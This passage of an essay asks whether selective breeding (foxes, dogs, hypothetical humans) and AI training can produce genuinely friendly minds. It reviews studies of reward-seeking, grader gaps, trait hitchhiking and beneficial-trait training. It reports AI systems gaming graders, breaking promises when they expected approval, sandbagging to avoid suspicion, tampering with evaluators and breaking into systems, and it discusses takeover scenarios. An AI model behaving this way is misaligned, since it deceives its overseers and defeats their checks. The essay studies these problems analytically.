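2. At seven or eight months, each fox gets a grade. Class III foxes flee or bite, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wag their tails and whine. In the sixth generation, the researchers had to add a higher grade, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that sought people out and licked them as dogs do.
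3. Only the tamest foxes breed, typically no more than 4% or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.

The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so that any change would come from the foxes' genes. They also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos to separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. They estimated that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people.

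Elite foxes made up only 2% of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, an account by the experimenters. Trut reports that their share rose to 18% by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth and 70% to 80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm for days, and all came back.

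The experiment shows that selecting on a behavioural test can make a population friendly without teaching any individual to be friendly. But the friendliness did not extend beyond what the test measured. Trut's group had graded foxes on how they treated people, not other foxes, and pups snarled fiercely at each other when they competed for a person's attention. An AI that developers select for kindness to its users might likewise be less kind to everyone else.

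### Where the foxes came from

The experiment began with farmed foxes, though people often retell it as one that turned wild foxes into pets, as the title of the Scientific American account does. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. The island's foxes were unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. Genetic tests on 24 foxes from the experiment found only maternal lines that came from Canada.

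Trut had already said in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes. Lord and colleagues argue that this head start explains why the foxes' behaviour changed so quickly. Belyaev was concentrating genetic variants already in the population, which is much faster than waiting for new ones to arise. When he tried to breed wild river otters, so few reproduced in captivity that he had to give up.

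But they mainly dispute the idea that selecting for tameness also changes ears, tails and coats. Pale patches and floppy ears had appeared on the Canadian farms before the experiment began. Patches were more common in the selected foxes (12%) than in unselected ones (1%), but both populations descend from so few animals that chance could explain the difference. According to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*, defenders of the experiment replied that finding these traits in the founders can't disprove the link. Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that there still isn't enough evidence for it.

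Even these critics accept that the selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, so the main result stands. But the experiment is evidence about selecting from a population in which some animals were already friendly. Language models may be more like the farm foxes than the otters in this respect, because the human text they learn from contains a lot of helpful behaviour that later training can strengthen.

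### Dogs and wolves

Dogs have lived with people for thousands of years, but nobody recorded how people selected them. Researchers therefore compare dogs with wolves that have had the same upbringing. (Modern wolves are relatives of the dog's ancestors, so the comparison is indirect.)

*Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 15 wolves and 12 dogs, all hand-raised, at the Wolf Science Center in Austria. Each animal and a trainer it knew well had to pull opposite ends of a rope at the same time to bring food within reach. If only one pulled, the rope came loose. The dogs did no better than the wolves. The wolves succeeded in 61.5% of trials and the dogs in 49%, a difference that could be due to chance.

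The wolves and dogs differed more in how they treated the trainer. Fourteen of the 15 wolves stole the trainer's end of the rope at least once, but only two of the 12 dogs did. When there were two trays of food, the wolves set off for the second one before the trainer in 60% of trials and the dogs in 35%. Range and colleagues propose that domestication made dogs more deferential, while dogs inherited their ability to cooperate from wolves.

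Other tests found similar differences. *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures* (Gácsi, Gyoöri and colleagues, 2009) reports that wolves took longer than dogs to make eye contact with a person who was pointing at something, and struggled more with their handler. Wolf pups also bit the handler more. Dogs look at people more than wolves do. *Evidence for the communicative function of human-directed gazing* cites a comparison in which this held even though the wolves had had much more human contact.

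Nobody is sure whether the dogs defer to people or just crave company. In a friendly setting, both motives lead a dog to stay close and cooperate. *Deference or sociability* (Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two through conflict. A familiar trainer played tug of war over a piece of food with each of 11 dogs and 12 wolves, protesting loudly. A deferential dog should back off, while a merely sociable one should carry on. The result was mixed, as the dogs pulled less vigorously than the wolves but approached the food faster. The difference would matter to an AI's developers because a deferential AI would stop when told to, while one that merely liked people's company might not.

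One defender of the breeding comparison raised a similar doubt in 2026 by imagining a superintelligence with the psychology of a dog. It might want the best possible owner, one who plays all day and never goes to work. Real people could hardly compete with an owner it had designed. It might then ignore people, forcibly change them or kill them while building a paradise for dogs and their perfect owners. Dogs have little chance to replace us, so their devotion doesn't tell us whether they want us in particular. The writer added that people actually breeding dogs toward superintelligence would have time to select for better values along the way.

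### Breeding people for friendliness

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, applied the comparison to people in 2022. He thought that humans bred for corrigibility and friendliness would quite likely have both, at least up to the present range of human behaviour. He also found it plausible that the breeding programme would keep working until it produced people far more capable than anyone alive now, if the smartest of the friendly people ran it carefully in every generation.

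He had given two reasons in an earlier exchange. Docility is much easier to breed for than concern for a precise and complicated goal. And the breeders needn't be much less intelligent than the people they are judging, because they can come from the previous generation, which is only slightly behind. Similarly, developers could use an AI nearly as capable as the next one to help train and check it.

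The fox experiment supports the claim about the present human range. Some people are already gentle and willing to accept correction, just as some farm foxes were already friendly, so a breeder would have plenty of variation to select from. We have much less evidence about what happens beyond that range. Breeders have produced animals unlike any wild ancestor, such as dogs far smaller than any wolf, but nobody has bred a species to be vastly more intelligent and checked whether it stayed docile. The chain of breeders also has to start with people who really are friendly, and each generation has to notice if the next is becoming less so.

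Unlike foxes, people would also know about the programme. Someone who wanted children could pretend to be friendly until the breeders had chosen. The breeders could start testing in early childhood, as Trut's group did with month-old pups, but a toddler's temperament reveals little about how an adult would use power.

Christiano called the conclusion tentative, but in November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. This is compatible with his view of breeding, since a careful programme could work but AI companies might run a careless one.

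### Traits that nobody is selecting

MIRI's researchers partly agreed with Christiano even in the earlier exchange. They granted that evolution's lack of foresight weakens the comparison with AI training. They also said that everyone working on safety at MIRI and OpenAI thought some kind of engineering could produce a safe and useful AGI, though they disagreed about what kind and how much.

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, a critic asked why its chapter on evolution didn't answer the breeding argument. A member of MIRI's staff replied in a personal capacity, expecting Yudkowsky and Soares to be lukewarm about the reply. The staff member gave the example of tigers, whose bright orange coats hide them well from deer and antelope, which can't easily tell orange from green. Selection made tigers hard for their prey to see, but nothing stopped them from becoming conspicuous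 to animals with better colour vision. Developers may similarly fail to notice some of the ways their AIs are changing.

Unlike tigers, pugs were shaped by breeders, who wanted flat faces and got dogs that also struggle to breathe. The MIRI staff member thinks AI will bring more surprises of this kind, because a dog breeder starts with a familiar animal that varies in fairly predictable ways. Many different internal AI designs could pass the same tests, and most might be unlike anything the developers had in mind.

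The critic objected that this treats all those designs as equally likely. Training tends to find simple solutions, so the question is whether people would want the simplest design that fits the training data. The critic added that developers can give much denser feedback than any breeder, who could hardly breed a dog to speak perfect English. The staff member accepted that the preference for simplicity is real and gives some hope, but didn't think it was strong enough to remove the problem, and said developers should have to show that they know how to choose the right data.

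Pugs show that selecting for a chosen trait doesn't guarantee a good result. They are a weaker reason to expect disaster from AI, because breeders can see that pugs wheeze and could select against wheezing if they cared to. The side effects to worry about are those that nobody notices until the AI has a lot of power.

### Competition as the selector

Developers don't have full control over which AIs succeed, because they compete with each other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this competition already amounts to natural selection. Selection requires only that individuals vary, pass on their traits, and leave more copies if they have certain traits. AI models vary, new versions descend from old ones, and the less competitive ones fall out of use. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and to let those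 agents make more and more decisions. He thinks the agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets all three conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals because an animal that takes what it can often leaves more offspring. Under domestication, a dog that bites people may never breed. Animals count as domesticated when people control their reproduction, and people still decide which AIs to develop and release. They also argue that fierce competition can lead to safe products if customers want safety, as it did in aviation, and that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that turn on their makers.

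Their answer is most convincing when the worry is open aggression. Passengers hear about plane crashes, so an airline gains customers by preventing them. But a customer who doesn't notice that an AI is deceiving or flattering them has no reason to switch to another, and may even prefer it. Boudry and Friederich admit that domestication can be shallow, since sheep still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if people let superintelligent AIs compete without human control, so much of the dispute depends on whether competition will push people to give up that control.

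### When selection favours helping people

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine mathematically when AIs that help people would win such a competition. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI copies that share the same weights. In each round, a copy either does something useful for people, which uses a fraction *c* of the resources that could have gone toward making more copies, or keeps all its resources for itself. Occasionally, with probability *p*, a failure hits the whole lineage at once, and the copies need people to restore them. People restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is one-half, a copy's behavior has no effect on its chance of being restored.

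In the simplest case, people always restore the helpful copies and never the selfish ones, and AIs can't restore themselves. If a fraction *f* of a lineage's copies are helpful, its growth is proportional to *f* in a failure and to 1 − *cf* in a normal round. Growth multiplies from round to round, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest value of

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

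A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the fraction of the time it is helpful, *f*, equals *p*/*c*, where *p* is the chance of a failure in each round and *c* is the cost of helping. With a failure in 2% of rounds and a cost of 10%, that fraction is 20%. An entirely selfish lineage grows faster at first, but the first failure wipes it out, so helping people works like insurance.

Mistakes by people and self-repair by AIs both make the insurance less valuable. If *a* is the AIs' ability to restore themselves, as a fraction of what people can do for them, the winning share becomes

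*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *a*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative. The same 2% and 10% then give these results:

| People's accuracy (*s*) | AIs' ability to restore themselves (*a*) | Helpful share that wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | about 15% |
| 90% | 0 | about 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | about 10% |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0% |

If people restore helpful and selfish copies equally often, selection does not favour helpfulness, however much the AIs depend on people. Helpful lineages may make humanity richer and better able to support AIs, but their selfish competitors get the same benefit without the effort of helping. People must therefore reward the aligned systems in particular.

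Regular rewards work much better than rescue after a failure. Suppose that in normal rounds people also give the copies they judge helpful a bonus equal to a fraction *B* of a copy's usual output. Selection then favours complete helpfulness if (2*s* − 1)*B* is at least *c*. With 90% accuracy (*s* = 0.9) and a cost of 10% (*c* = 0.1), a bonus of 12.5% is enough.

The model supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that human choices can make alignment the winning strategy, and Hendrycks's claim that this can stop being true as AIs become more independent. Lo and Zhao also point out that checking AIs takes effort, while people who don't check can share the benefits, so checking may die out. If the checks are unreliable, harsh penalties can also backfire by favouring AIs that only look aligned or that evade control.

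Here, though, "aligned" describes only a service that a copy performs in some rounds. A lineage that is selfish 80% of the time is hardly tame. Lo and Zhao show that selection can favour some helpfulness but too little for humans to survive.

### Selecting by test scores

A breeder can only select for what a test measures. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated populations of AI models, each with a set of "beliefs". Each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate value for how much good or harm it did in the world. Deceptive beliefs scored well but did harm. Models with higher test scores were more likely to leave copies in the next generation.

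When test scores were unrelated to real value, about a quarter of the possible beliefs were deceptive, but they made up about 35% of the final population. When scores matched value perfectly, no deceptive beliefs remained at the end. In another version, Eicher drew 10% of the beliefs from a deceptive cluster, and about 32% of the final population was classed as deceptive. That 32% includes harmful, high-scoring beliefs from other clusters, so the real increase was probably less than threefold.

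Eicher then tried several remedies. Better evaluators reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 4 percentage points, but test scores fell too. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs, without improving the evaluators, reduced the models' real value. Combining better evaluators, changing tests and random mutation cut the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 points and raised real value without lowering test scores. Eicher didn't try these measures in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. We can learn little about real AIs from the exact numbers, because real AIs' values aren't lists of separate beliefs with fixed scores. But the basic problem doesn't depend on those details, because selection by an imperfect test keeps whatever passes it.

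None of the simulated models was trying to fool anyone, and neither are foxes. A pup that licks an experimenter's hand doesn't know that this will decide whether it gets to breed, so its behaviour in the test is a fair sample of how it treats people in similar situations. An AI, however, may know that it is being tested. Lo and Zhao note that in the OpenAI evaluation during which agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Foxes and dogs are good evidence that selection can shape how a mind treats people, but only for minds that can't foresee the test. If an AI can tell when someone is grading it, selection may favour good behaviour only at those times.

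## Experiments that compare a learner's goals with its training signal

Researchers can rerun an artificial learner's training under different conditions to see how its goals change, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with sweeter fruit or earlier contraception. They also know the training signal exactly, because they wrote it. They can repeat a run from a different random start, change only one feature of the environment, or compare copies of the learner saved at several stages. Some of these learners are language models, so experiments on them give direct evidence about the kind of mind that AI companies build. The nurse and the foxes are evidence about that kind of mind only by analogy.

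### When a proxy makes the better reward

In Ackley and Littman's 1991 simulation, selection shaped the part of each creature that evaluated its situation, and eventually found evaluations that kept the creatures alive. This left open which inborn reward would be best. An obvious guess is fitness itself. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, set out a framework in which researchers can check that guess:

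1. Fix a measure of fitness and a range of environments in which the learner might find itself.
2. Give the learner a candidate reward, let it live and learn, and record the fitness it achieves.
3. Do the same for the other candidates. The optimal reward is the one whose learners achieve the highest fitness on average.

If fitness is one of the candidate rewards, the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness, and it can do better when the learner is limited.

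An imaginary animal eats ten meals in its life, each from one of two plants. Only one plant is nourishing, and the animal's number of offspring depends on how many nourishing meals it eats. If offspring are its only reward, the reward comes after the last meal, too late for the animal to learn from it, so it picks plants at random and gets five nourishing meals on average.

Now give the animal an inborn reward for sweetness instead, and let one of the plants be sweet. After a single meal it knows which plant to prefer. Where the sweet plant is the nourishing one, the animal gets ten nourishing meals if its first pick was right and nine if it was wrong, or 9.5 on average. Where the sweet plant is the useless one, it gets 0.5 on average. If the sweet plant is nourishing in a fraction *q* of habitats, the overall average is

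9.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 + 9*q*.

| Habitats where the sweet plant is nourishing | Nourishing meals with a sweet tooth | Nourishing meals with fitness as the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 8.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 5 |

So a designer who cared only about the animal's fitness would give it a sweet tooth whenever choosing sweet food was right more than half the time. A gap between what an animal wants and what improves its fitness can be good design. But if the sweet-toothed animal's descendants move to a world like the one in the bottom row, they will do much worse than animals that choose at random.

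The advantage also depends on the animal not being able to work out what leads to offspring. If fitness were its reward, an animal that understood nutrition from birth could get ten nourishing meals in every habitat, and a sweet tooth would only hinder it. Human ancestors became much better at working out such things, but kept the inborn rewards of animals that couldn't. A very capable AI would also have less need of proxies, and would be better at finding shortcuts to satisfy any it had.

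Singh and colleagues report that the search for good rewards can produce both kinds of motive that psychologists distinguish: doing something for its own sake and doing it for an external payoff. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no sharp line separates the two. Rewards differ in how directly they are connected with evolutionary success, and curiosity's connection is less direct than hunger's. But the framework compares rewards that stay fixed for life. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) notes that fixed rewards can limit how well agents adapt, and uses simulations to test an algorithm that updates the rewards as conditions change.

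### The agent that ran past the coin

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published another experiment along with the one about keys and boxes. They trained an agent to play a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent became good at the game, but when the experimenters put the coin somewhere else, it tended to ignore the coin and run to the right-hand end.

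As with the red doors, the reward was correct, but running to the right earned the same score as getting the coin in every training level. The experiment supports the fourth claim in the argument from evolution with evidence from a machine learner whose whole history is on record.

The standard remedy is to vary the training so that pursuing the proxy doesn't always achieve the intended goal. If the coin is sometimes on the left, an agent that always runs right loses points, and training corrects it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this may not work on a more sophisticated learner. Suppose a model learns to work out what the program or person grading its answers will reward. As long as the grader rewards getting the coin, this model will get it wherever the developers put it, so no training level shows whether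 its goal is the coin or the score.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader in some way and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Sometimes this is visible in the model's written reasoning. In one example, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward an even one. The model reasoned about the conflict and answered 4.

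Such reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of cases, but took the action the grader would reward in 39% to 42%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI therefore developed a way to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. They describe it in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026):

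1. Write a large set of fake articles, papers and textbook passages. In these, the grader prefers one style of computer code, and some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. Train a copy of the model on these documents until it has absorbed them as background knowledge.
3. Train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning any preferences, and count how often each copy uses the first style.

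The measure of reward-seeking, the "grader gap", is the first copy's rate of using the style minus the second's. If 70% of the first copy's programs used the style and 30% of the second's did, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed neither authority would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the users would have a negative gap. The swap helps control for the possibility that the documents make a style more common just by mentioning it a lot. That effect would be about equal in both copies, so it largely cancels out.

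The researchers applied this to versions of o3 saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which used rewards to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap trended upward during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, so the model wasn't just becoming more obedient in general.

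Another version of the experiment dealt with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
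| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had read any of the documents. Someone who saw only the 9% would have thought the model was very honest. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator.

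To validate the method, the researchers tested it on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests for reward. On one coding style, the retrained model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The researchers also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided with the authority it had learned to flatter.

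The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and didn't find the effect. Perhaps the effect depends on how much reinforcement learning a model gets, or on what the tasks reward. One company's run shows that training can push a model toward its grader, but not that it usually does.

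### Closer to the signal, but not aligned

As o3's training continued, its behaviour came to depend more on its estimate of what the training signal was. Anyone who had used humans as the model for AI might well have predicted the opposite, because evolution is supposed to illustrate minds that drift away from their training signal. People mostly carried on as before after they found out about genetic fitness.

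The invented animal suggests why the two cases differ. It couldn't learn from a reward for offspring because the reward arrived only once, at the end of its life. A language model is graded after each of a very large number of tasks, and it has learned about grading from human text. Under those conditions, working out what the grader rewards earns higher grades, and training can strengthen that strategy.

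A learner's goals can match its training signal perfectly and still differ from what its developers want, because the grader is only a stand-in for what they want. This result is therefore not good news about alignment. Nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that breaks promises whenever it expects a grader to approve. A reader of *Physics of RL*, an essay on how reward-seeking emerges, illustrated the problem with an AI health coach whose reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The coach might take control of its reward and set it to the maximum, force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, or suggest good exercise routines and encourage the user. The first two outcomes score higher than the third on the measure used to train the coach.

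Højmark and colleagues give several reasons to expect trouble from a reward-seeker. If the grader makes mistakes, the model will aim for what looks right to the grader, even when it is wrong. If there is no grader, it isn't clear what the model will do, since there is no approval to seek. And if developers catch it misbehaving and train against that, it may learn only that this behaviour loses points.

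Their test also doesn't show why a model cares about the grader. It might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other aim later. The same question arises for Carlsmith's imagined descendants, some of whom want children for their own sake and some for power. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take a wider family of similar motives just as seriously. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests how wide that family could be, because it counts a pattern of thought as selected if it has influence once the AI is in use. An AI that wanted that influence would be the closest counterpart to a person who wants genetic fitness.

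### How unrewarded traits spread

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen traits unrelated to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this effect using mathematics from evolutionary biology.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 right and 50 wrong. Thirty of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones flatter the user, so half of all its answers are flattering. A training step that rewards only correctness then makes right answers 1.2 times as common and wrong answers 0.8 times as common. The model now gives 30 × 1.2 = 36 flattering right answers and 20 × 0.8 = 16 flattering wrong ones. The total has risen from 50 to 52, even though the reward didn't depend on flattery.

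In general, give each answer a score *s* for how much of the trait it has, and let *ω* be the factor by which training changes its probability. The trait's average level was the mean of *s* and becomes the mean of *ωs*. Probabilities have to add up to 1 both before and after, so the mean of *ω* is 1. The change in the average level is therefore

mean(*ωs*) − mean(*ω*) × mean(*s*),

which is the covariance of *ω* and *s*. In the example this is 0.52 − 1 × 0.50 = 0.02. A trait spreads if the answers that have it are, on the whole, the ones that training makes more likely. Biologists know this as the Price equation, published in 1970. (The full equation has a second term for traits that themselves change from one generation to the next. For a trait that can be read off the answer, that term is zero.)

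Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that did multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from another person. Across runs, the hints were right 10% to 90% of the time, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured how far a wrong hint could sway the model on 512 other questions. The equation's estimates closely followed the measured changes over 100 training steps.

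The Price equation holds whenever the proportions of a population change, for whatever reason, so it would apply equally well to the share of red cars on a road. That it also describes reinforcement learning therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is a form of natural selection, or that the argument from evolution applies to it. The equation doesn't remove any of the differences between natural selection and AI training, and it doesn't predict which answers training will favour.

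Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood address that harder question in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). They break the change in a trait down into the training pressures that cause it, so that developers can find and remove the one responsible for a bad trait. *Physics of RL* offers a hypothesis about one such pressure, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

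A model that makes 1,000 practice attempts at one kind of task can get very good at tricks that work only on that task. If it instead makes ten attempts at each of 100 kinds, each trick gets at most ten attempts, while the habit of thinking about reward, by asking what is being checked, can improve on all 1,000. In the essay's toy model of this, the less likely a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before the habit becomes dominant, but enough variety always overcomes a low starting point. This holds only if thinking about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that every attempt is either wholly reward-seeking or not at all.

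If the prediction is right, developers face a dilemma. Varied training fixed the agent that ran past the coin by removing crude proxies, but it may also favour the one proxy that no amount of moving the coin can expose. However, variety favours any habit that earns reward across many tasks. One reader of the essay pointed out that arithmetic is such a habit too. Honesty could be another, if graders everywhere can recognise and reward it.

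### Good behaviour that carries over

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and found improvements on a broad set of alignment tests. OpenAI didn't publish its scenarios or data, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, built their own and repeated the experiment on a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B. After only 100 training steps, the model showed more of the desired traits in subject areas left out of the training. It also did better on separate alignment tests and was harder to prompt into a bad persona.

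The effect was much weaker on the other models the researchers tried. They suspect that their scenarios weren't good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

Unlike in the coin experiment, what the model learned still worked when the setting changed. This is evidence against the view that training only ever produces habits tied to the training environment. It is less clear exactly what the model learned, because it would do better on new alignment tests whether it had come to care about truth or had learned what scores well on them. Giving two copies of the improved model opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help distinguish these possibilities.

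A trait also has to survive later training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines models after character training, which teaches a model the personality and values in a written description. Among other things, these models preferred cheese and favoured American options. After more reinforcement learning on harmless prompts, the preference for cheese remained at 90% or above in every version, while the preference for America ranged from 19% to 89%. After ordinary training on coding, the preference for America was 59.5% in models whose description simply assigned them rules and 77% in models whose description grounded the rules in values.

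Loyalty to cheese has no practical use in an AI, but the comparison shows that later training can leave one trait almost unchanged while weakening another. Results on more serious traits were mixed. Even after training that rewarded cheating, the models showed extreme misbehaviour in at most 0.5% of cases. But on a test of lying, models with assigned rules still lied 29% of the time, and those whose rules came with values lied 20% of the time.

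All of these successes depend on somebody rewarding the right things. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), which combines a theory of selection with experiments on small neural networks, states this condition explicitly. Its learners come to resolve conflicts between their objectives in the ways their environment rewards, which counts as alignment only to the extent that the environment "actually rewards appropriate conduct".

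### Whether experiments make the analogies unnecessary

Pope had already shifted much of his argument's support from human learning to results from machine learning. This is understandable, since the coin experiment supports the modest point about training and goals without assuming that natural selection resembles gradient descent. Evolution seems to add little, if anything, to questions about how current training methods shape current models.

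Trained models also address a gap in the argument from trustworthy people, since the nurse isn't a product of machine learning. A single trained model that was reliably good to others would prove that machine learning can produce one, even if many other models failed. The experiments on beneficial traits are a step toward such an example, though better scores on several tests are a much lower standard than the nurse's thirty years of not cheating patients.

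None of these models is a superintelligence, as critics usually point out, so today's results don't guarantee how a more powerful model would behave. The agent in the video game looked perfect until someone moved the coin, and a model may behave well until it is powerful enough that nobody can stop it. But evolution and trustworthy people don't test superintelligence either, so anyone who rejects evidence from language models because they are too weak should also reject evidence from humans.

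Experiments can also reveal trends, which a single history like human evolution can't. The comparison between early and late versions of o3 is a small example. With enough such comparisons, researchers could see whether reward-seeking rises or falls as models become more capable, and make a reasoned guess about the next model. The human case still has some value as evidence about what minds do once they can remake their whole environment, which no experiment has tested. Humans are the only minds known to have reached that point, and a single example provides only a little evidence.

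A more serious difficulty is that the experiments may become less trustworthy as models improve. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognised the test. One reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. To avoid this problem, they instilled beliefs through training, but a more capable model might recognise that as well. They also cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the answers to a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Outside such experiments, AI agents from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests in 2026, which nobody had intended.

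So direct evidence is strongest for models too weak to see what the experimenter is doing. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and a model that always believed this would be very hard to tell from an honest one.

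## Trustworthy people: what they show and how far it reaches

People can also behave well only because someone might be checking. If fear of losing her licence was the only reason the nurse never cheated a patient, she is much like the version of o3 that kept its promise when it believed a grader would reward honesty. The argument from trustworthy people requires that some people behave well without that pressure.

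### How people treat strangers

In 2019 the economist Alain Cohn and colleagues published a test of this using 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant gave each wallet to someone behind the counter of a place like a bank, hotel, museum or post office, claimed to have found it in the street, and hurried off. The wallet was a clear plastic case containing a shopping list, usually a key, and business cards with the supposed owner's email address. Some also held about $13 in local money.

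Overall, 40% of the people who received a wallet without money emailed the owner, compared with 51% of those who received one with money. In three countries, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet (US, UK and Poland) | Share of people who emailed the owner |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| About $13 | 61% |
| About $94 | 72% |

A group of Americans asked to predict the results expected the opposite pattern, but people seem to have cared both about the owner and about not being a thief. In these three countries, people were about nine percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner. People also said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

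Still, no one emailed the owner about nearly half of the wallets with money, and how often people emailed varied greatly between countries. A later study in China found that many people who hadn't emailed the owner had kept the wallet safe, so counting emails understates honesty in some places.

Giving away a kidney is much more demanding than returning a wallet. A few hundred Americans a year, or one or two adults in a million, donate one to a stranger. Of all living kidney donors in the US between 1994 and 2009, about 3 in 10,000 died within 90 days of the operation. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues scanned the brains of 19 people who had donated to strangers and 20 who hadn't. The donors' right amygdala, a region that helps people recognise fear, was larger on average and responded more strongly to frightened faces. Earlier studies had found roughly the reverse in people with psychopathic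 traits. The groups were small, so these findings are only suggestive.

Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of callousness, manipulation and lack of remorse. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues pooled studies of more than 11,000 adults in 2021 and estimated that 4.5% of the general population meets the criteria. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they counted only studies that used the standard clinical checklist.

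People who give a kidney to a stranger are rare, as are people who lack a conscience. Most people are somewhere in between, and how honest they are depends partly on the circumstances. But the argument from trustworthy people is an existence proof, so some good examples are enough.

### A process that must exist

In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that their field was neglecting its best evidence. They began with a standard exercise, designing an AI that wants to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. People working on it tended to start with idealised mathematical agents, even though some people already care about diamonds. Their genomes and life histories together led them to care, so some process that produces such a mind must exist, even if nobody can yet describe it. The same reasoning applies to people who care about other people.

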